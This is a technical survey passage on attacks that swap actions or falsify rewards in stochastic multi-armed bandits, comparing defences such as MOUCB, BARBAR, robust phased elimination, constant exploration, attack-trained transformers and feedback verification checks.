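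Liu and Lai prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the pseudo-regret is O(max(log T, A)) for a given set of arms. If A is of order log T, MOUCB's regret is still logarithmic, whereas ordinary UCB can lose a fixed amount in almost every round. (The constants in their theorem are too small by a factor of up to four, because the last step of the proof replaces a sum of two terms with the larger one. The order is unaffected. The proof also counts only the arms that the learner picks, but the loss in the swapped rounds themselves adds at most A · D.)

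The following argument, which Liu and Lai do not give, shows that no learner can do much better. Suppose one of K arms has a mean reward of 0.9, the others have identical reward distributions with a mean of 0.2, and the attacker redirects the first A pulls of the good arm to one of the others. All arms look the same until the attacker has made all A redirections. After KA/2 rounds, at most half of the arms can have been pulled A times. If the good arm's position is random, the learner therefore has at least an even chance of having lost 0.7 in every round so far, for a total of 0.35 · KA. Even a learner that knows A cannot avoid a loss proportional to KA.

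### The price of protection in the simulation

Liu and Lai tested MOUCB on ten arms with means from 0.1 to 1.0 over ten million rounds, and again averaged the results over 20 trials. The target arm had a mean of 0.6. The attacker could make at most 2,000 swaps. The learner used A = 3,000, so MOUCB spent its first 60,000 rounds pulling every arm 6,000 times.

MOUCB picked the best arm in nearly every round under both the LCB attack and the oracle attack, and its curves almost matched the one for no attack. Ordinary UCB settled on the target arm and lost about 0.4 per round, or four million in total.

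Liu and Lai say that MOUCB under attack achieves "almost the same performance" as UCB without attack. This is true of the share of rounds in which it picks the best arm, but not of the regret. MOUCB's initial pulls alone add 27,000 to the regret, since the gaps of the ten arms add up to 4.5. A calculation that ignores noise and assumes σ = 0.1, as in their first attack simulation, puts MOUCB's total regret at about 53,000 even without an attack, compared with only about 40 for UCB. Their plot appears to show regret divided by the ten million rounds. Its scale ends at 0.006, which corresponds to a total regret of 60,000 and is consistent with the estimate for MOUCB.

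The protection therefore adds more than a thousand times UCB's normal regret, but it prevents a loss about 75 times as large as the regret it adds. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how likely an attack is and how well the operator can estimate A. The initial phase grows in proportion to A, and with A = 50,000 it would take up a tenth of the run.

The simulated attacks are a mild test, because they spread their swaps over eight arms and use them up within the first few thousand rounds. By the end of the initial phase, the oracle attack has lowered the best arm's average by only about 0.04. An attacker who used all 2,000 swaps on the best arm would lower its average from 1.0 to 0.7, below those of two other arms. MOUCB would still recover, because the best arm's index would be about 1.58, well above its true mean, and the learner would return to it after a few thousand pulls of the two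 arms that look better.

### Do defences against falsified rewards stop swaps?

Liu and Lai write that earlier defences do not apply to action manipulation, citing *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018), which is motivated by click fraud and fake reviews. That paper uses the model mentioned earlier, in which the attacker cannot see the learner's choice but does see the reward, between 0 and 1, that every arm has drawn for the round. A round's corruption is the largest change to any arm's reward, and C is the total corruption over all rounds.

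In this model too, a reward attacker can imitate a swap by showing arm j's reward for that round as arm i's. This changes one number by at most 1, so A swaps amount to at most A units of corruption if the attacker changes only the arm that the learner picks. This conversion and the conclusions drawn from it here are derivations, not published theorems.

What remains is whether a defence still works when the attacker sees the learner's choice. It does for the simplest algorithm of Lykouris and colleagues, which is for a known C. The algorithm is a form of active arm elimination. It pulls the remaining arms in turn and permanently drops an arm when another arm's average exceeds its own by more than the sum of their error margins. For an arm with n pulls, the margin is

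√( log(2KT/δ) / n ) + C / n.

The term C / n is the most that the corruption can have moved the average. Since the algorithm uses no randomness, an attacker can always predict its next choice, so seeing the choice is no advantage. Setting C = A makes the algorithm safe against any attacker who makes at most A swaps. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss from its own choices is

O( Σ_i log(KT/δ) / gap_i + K·A ),

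using a refinement that Lykouris and colleagues mention for this algorithm. The swapped rounds add at most A, because the environment may play a bad arm when the learner picks a good one. Liu and Lai's claim is therefore too broad. A defence with the same dependence on A as MOUCB already existed for bounded rewards.

This algorithm also defends against an attacker who mixes the two manipulations. If the operator rejects rewards outside the valid range, no single intervention of either type can change a reward by more than 1. An operator who can limit the total number of interventions therefore does not need to know which attack to expect.

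MOUCB has an advantage over active arm elimination when the arms' means are close together. If click-through rates range from 2% to 6%, the spread D is 0.04, so a swap can do at most 1/25 of the harm that the margin C / n allows for. Once MOUCB has enough data to estimate D accurately, it needs far less exploration to guard against the same number of swaps.

### Defences that depend on hiding the choice

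Active arm elimination with a wide margin requires the total corruption C as an input, and the wide margin adds regret even when nobody attacks. Lykouris and colleagues' main algorithm avoids both problems by running about log T copies of active arm elimination, called layers. In each round it selects layer ℓ with probability about 2^(−ℓ). A layer selected with probability 1/C receives about one unit of corruption in expectation, however the attacker divides its C units. Layers that run rarely are therefore reliable, and when one of them drops an arm, all layers that run more often drop it too.

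With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is

O( Σ_i [ (K·C·log(KT/δ) + log T) / gap_i ] · log(KT/δ) ).

Here C multiplies the usual regret. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, improved this to

O( K·C + Σ_i (log T / gap_i) · log((K/δ) log T) ),

where the corruption only adds to it. Their algorithm, BARBAR, never drops an arm permanently. It works in epochs of increasing length and uses only the previous epoch's data to estimate each arm's gap. It then pulls an arm with estimated gap g about λ/g² times in the next epoch, in random order, where λ is a large constant. An arm that looks bad because of an attack gets a new chance in every epoch.

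The random order is essential. Suppose an epoch has N rounds and the learner plans about n pulls of arm i. An attacker who cannot see the choices has to spread its total corruption C over all N rounds. Only a share n/N of it affects arm i, so the arm's average shifts by about C/N. An attacker who sees the choices can concentrate all of C on the pulls of arm i and shift the average by C/n, which is far larger if the learner rarely picks that arm.

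An action attacker sees the learner's choices. In the model of Lykouris and colleagues, its strategy is a standing rule, such as "whenever the learner picks a non-target arm, play the worst arm". This rule adds to the total corruption C in every round, because the arms that the learner did not pick would also have returned false rewards. In the three-arm example with means 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5, redirecting arm 1 to arm 2 adds at least 0.7 per round on average, or 700,000 in a million rounds, even though the attacker makes the swap only when the learner picks arm 1. With K = 3, the term K·C alone exceeds the number of rounds, so the guarantee for BARBAR is vacuous.

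Liu and Lai are right that the attack also defeats BARBAR (at least in long runs) and the multi-layer algorithm. Under the standing rule, every arm's feedback comes from a fixed distribution and the target looks best. BARBAR's guarantee for an uncorrupted bandit then implies that it picks non-target arms only slightly more than log T times. The multi-layer algorithm fails in the same way, with order log² T swaps.

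BARBAR's constants make it fail slowly. For three arms, δ = 0.05 and a million rounds, λ is about 9,400. A calculation from the published algorithm, ignoring noise, gives 240,000 picks of arm 1 under the oracle attack, compared with 14 for UCB. An attacker would need 240,000 swaps, so BARBAR is much harder to steer than UCB over a million rounds. This is because it has barely finished exploring by then, which would also give it high regret without an attacker.

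### When nobody knows the budget

*Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues, 2020) assumes an attacker who sees both the chosen arm and the noise in its reward. C, its measure of the attack's size, includes only changes to the rewards of arms that the learner picks. This is the right measure for a standing rule. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, A swaps again add at most A to C.

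A swap from arm i to arm j can be counted more tightly, as corruption of only |μ_i − μ_j|, because the noise in arm j's reward also averages to zero. The conversion then also works for normally distributed rewards, provided the guarantee's proof still holds when the attacker can choose which arm's noise the learner receives.

The algorithm, Robust Phased Elimination, works in epochs that double in length and estimates the arms' means from the current epoch alone. It pulls every arm used in the estimate at least a minimum number of times, so that a few false rewards cannot dominate that arm's average. At the end of each epoch, it removes arms whose estimated means are below the highest estimate by more than an allowance for noise and corruption. An ordinary bandit is the special case in which each arm has its own coordinate, after suitable scaling.

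For a fixed number of arms, the regret bounds hold with high probability and have the following orders, ignoring log log T factors.

| Budget | Falsified rewards totalling C | A swaps, rewards between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Known to the learner | √T + C log T | √T + A log T |
| Unknown | √T + C log T + C² | √T + A log T + A² |

The right-hand column follows from the conversion and includes the reward lost in swapped rounds, which adds at most A. In the version for an unknown budget, the allowance for corruption is capped at order √T / log T and halves each epoch once it falls below that cap. The algorithm is therefore most cautious when a wrong decision would do the most lasting damage. It may mistakenly remove the best arm, but only if a nearly equally good one remains.

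Because of the A² term, the guarantee is useful only while A is well below √T, which is about 3,200 for ten million rounds. Bogunovic and colleagues show that this limit is nearly unavoidable when rewards are falsified. If an algorithm guarantees regret of at most R without corruption, there is a two-armed problem in which corruption of 2R makes its regret grow in proportion to T. The algorithm cannot distinguish an honest environment in which the target arm is best from an attacked one in which it is not.

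The same trade-off applies to swaps. By the earlier oracle argument, a learner with regret R(T) without an attack makes at most R(T) / D_K non-target picks under attack, where D_K is the target's lead over the worst arm. An attacker with that many swaps can redirect every one of those picks. A learner that withstands A swaps must therefore have regret of more than about A · D_K without an attack on some problem. So no algorithm can have logarithmic regret without an attack and also withstand every attack that uses a large enough multiple of log T swaps. MOUCB's regret of 53,000 without an attack results from this trade-off, though a better algorithm might reduce the constant.

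### Exploration that never fades

Random exploration forces an attacker to keep cancelling good rewards, as Zuo's lower bound for epsilon-greedy shows. If the exploration rate never decays, the attacker must do this until the end of the run.

*Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (Zuo, 2024) presents two simple defence algorithms that achieve a competitive ratio, which compares an algorithm's reward with that of an ideal benchmark, arbitrarily close to 1. The defences draw on smoothed analysis and behavioural economics. In a smoothed response, the learner favours arms that look better but always gives the others some chance of being chosen.

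A calculation for epsilon-greedy with a constant ε shows how the idea works against both attackers, though it is not Zuo's analysis. In the three-arm example, a learner that picks a random arm in 3% of a million rounds picks arm 1 at random about 10,000 times. To keep that arm's average below 0.5 until the end, a reward attacker must subtract at least 4,000 in total from its rewards. An action attacker must redirect at least 5,700 pulls to arm 2, whereas 14 were enough against UCB.

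An attacker with fewer swaps can still mislead the learner temporarily. Each swap offsets the genuine reward from less than one other pull of arm 1, so 14 swaps last for about 25 exploratory pulls, or 2,500 rounds. The learner then identifies arm 1 as the best and loses about 1,000 from the deception instead of 400,000.

Random exploration reduces the learner's reward by about 11,000, or 1.2% of what the best arm would earn. This loss grows in proportion to T, as it does with any constant exploration rate. But the operator does not need to know A, and no attack with a cost of o(T) can control the learner for more than a vanishing share of the rounds. A smaller ε reduces the loss but also lowers the attack cost.

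### Training a learner on attacks

In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026) replace the hand-written rule with a transformer, the neural network design behind language models. They start from an existing method that trains the network on many bandit problems to predict the best arm from a record of past choices and rewards. On a new problem, the network's parameters stay fixed, and it learns only from the growing record.

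They then train the network further while attackers learn to falsify its rewards. The bandit experiments use 200 training problems with one attacker each. Each problem runs for 500 rounds and has five arms, with means drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and normal noise with σ = 0.3. The attacker alters the reward in a random 40% of rounds by adding an amount that depends on the arm. It is penalised if the overall size of these amounts exceeds a budget of 3. It aims to reduce the learner's true reward rather than to promote a particular arm.

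The table shows the average regret over 500 rounds, without an attack and with an attacker trained against that learner.

| Learner | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained on attacks | 13.0 | 24.2 |
| Transformer without that training | 11.5 | 59.4 |
| Thompson sampling | 8.7 | 94.3 |
| UCB | 16.0 | 88.1 |
| UCB with trimmed averages | 15.8 | 82.5 |

The last learner ignores a share of each arm's highest and lowest rewards, a standard protection against outliers, but this helps only slightly here. Sasnauskas and colleagues suggest that the transformer does better partly because it has learned which bandit problems are plausible, so it can discount feedback that fits none of them.

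The transformer's protection depends on the attacks used in training. Against an adaptive attacker, which chooses its changes based on the record so far, the transformer in the table did about as badly as the classical algorithms, with a regret of 88.1. Training against adaptive attackers reduced that regret to 37.1 but raised the regret without an attack to 21.3. There is no guarantee for attacks unlike those in training. Sasnauskas and colleagues did not compare the transformer with the multi-layer algorithm or other mainly theoretical methods.

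They did not test attacks that swap the action. The same training could include such attackers, but knowing which problems are plausible would probably help less than it does against reward manipulation. After a swap, the learner receives an ordinary reward from another arm. If the attacker redirects every pull of one arm to another, the resulting record could also have come from a bandit problem with no attacker.

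### Checking the feedback

Checks outside the algorithm can detect an attack directly, but each covers only part of a round. The table lists what four of them can detect.

| Check | Falsified rewards | Swapped actions |
|---|---|---|
| Is the reward in the valid range? | only impossible values | none |
| Is the arm's record consistent over time? | large shifts in its average | large shifts in its average |
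| Did the environment really produce this reward? | yes | only if the check also names the arm |
| Which action did the environment carry out? | none | yes |

*Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2024) adapted the consistency check from a statistical test of homogeneity. After each pull of an arm, the learner computes the interval of values within β(n) of the arm's average recorded reward, where n is the number of rewards recorded for that arm and β is the error bound that the attackers use. If the intervals computed for an arm so far have no point in common, the learner raises an alarm. Without an attack, the probability that all the intervals contain their arms' true means is at least 1 − δ, so the probability of any false alarm during the whole run is at most δ.

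In the three-arm example with σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a first reward of 0.9 from arm 1 gives an interval from 0.57 to 1.23. The attack of Jun and colleagues then lowers the next reward by about 2.7. This reduces the average to −0.45 and the upper end of the new interval to −0.19, so the test raises an alarm at once.

Wang and colleagues prove that this holds more generally. Suppose the first reward of the first arm exceeds the target's mean by more than β(1). If an attack on UCB then goes undetected, the learner very probably picks the target only a limited number of times, unless the attack cost grows in proportion to T. A similar result holds for epsilon-greedy. In the example, the first reward from arm 1 meets this condition about 77% of the time. In sufficiently long runs, the test should therefore catch a reward attack that almost always succeeds with at least about that probability.

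The guarantee is vacuous for clicks because, with σ = 0.5, β(1) is about 1.6, and no reward between 0 and 1 can exceed the target's mean by that much. The test may still raise an alarm later, when the intervals are narrower, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

Wang and colleagues consider only falsified rewards, but the test can also react to swaps. The LCB attack lets one genuine reward of 0.9 through and then sends the pulls of arm 1 to arm 2. Ignoring noise, the interval after the fifth pull runs from 0.16 to 0.52 and no longer overlaps the first interval, so the alarm comes after four swaps. The alarm shows that the arm's feedback has changed but not why, since a genuine change in readers' tastes could also trigger it. Wang and colleagues leave open what the learner should do next, though they mention restarting its estimates.

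The test compares an arm's rewards only with one another, so a consistent record can still be wrong. Verification compares the record with an independent source. Rangi and colleagues study this for falsified rewards in their work on limited data verification, where the learner can obtain a limited number of uncontaminated rewards. A simple calculation shows why a limited number can be enough. To compare two arms whose means differ by a known gap, with an error probability of about 1/T for each average, the learner needs roughly

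8σ² log T / gap²

verified rewards from each arm. In the three-arm example with a million rounds and a gap of 0.4, this is seven per arm. A learner that bases its decision on these 21 rewards alone can ignore everything the attacker does to the others. With clicks and a gap of 0.04, it would need about 17,000 per arm, which may be too many to check by hand.

Verifying only the amount of a reward does not stop action manipulation. If a shop asks its payment company whether a customer spent 20 dollars, the answer will be yes even if an attacker replaced the product on the page. The shop also has to ask what the customer bought.

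An operator can detect swapped actions by comparing the action the learner logged with an independent record of the action executed. The record must reach the operator by a route the attacker does not control, or the attacker could falsify it as well. This check does not protect against reward manipulation, because the environment still executes the right action.

The operator does not have to confirm every round. In the three-arm example, the LCB attack makes all of its 18 or so swaps during the first 19 picks of arm 1. Confirming the first hundred picks of each arm would therefore reveal every swap with 300 checks. Confirming a random tenth of a million rounds would take 100,000 checks and miss every swap about 15% of the time. Random checks work better against an attack that promotes the worst arm, because that attack also redirects about 1% of the target's own pulls. Checking 500 of those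 pulls at random would almost certainly find a redirected one.

If the learner has a complete record of executed actions, its averages stay sound and redirected pulls no longer count as pulls of the chosen arm. When the attacker keeps redirecting pulls of arm 1, the best arm, its pull count stays low and its exploration bonus stays high, so UCB keeps choosing it. The attacker must then swap actions in almost every round to prevent the best arm from being pulled.
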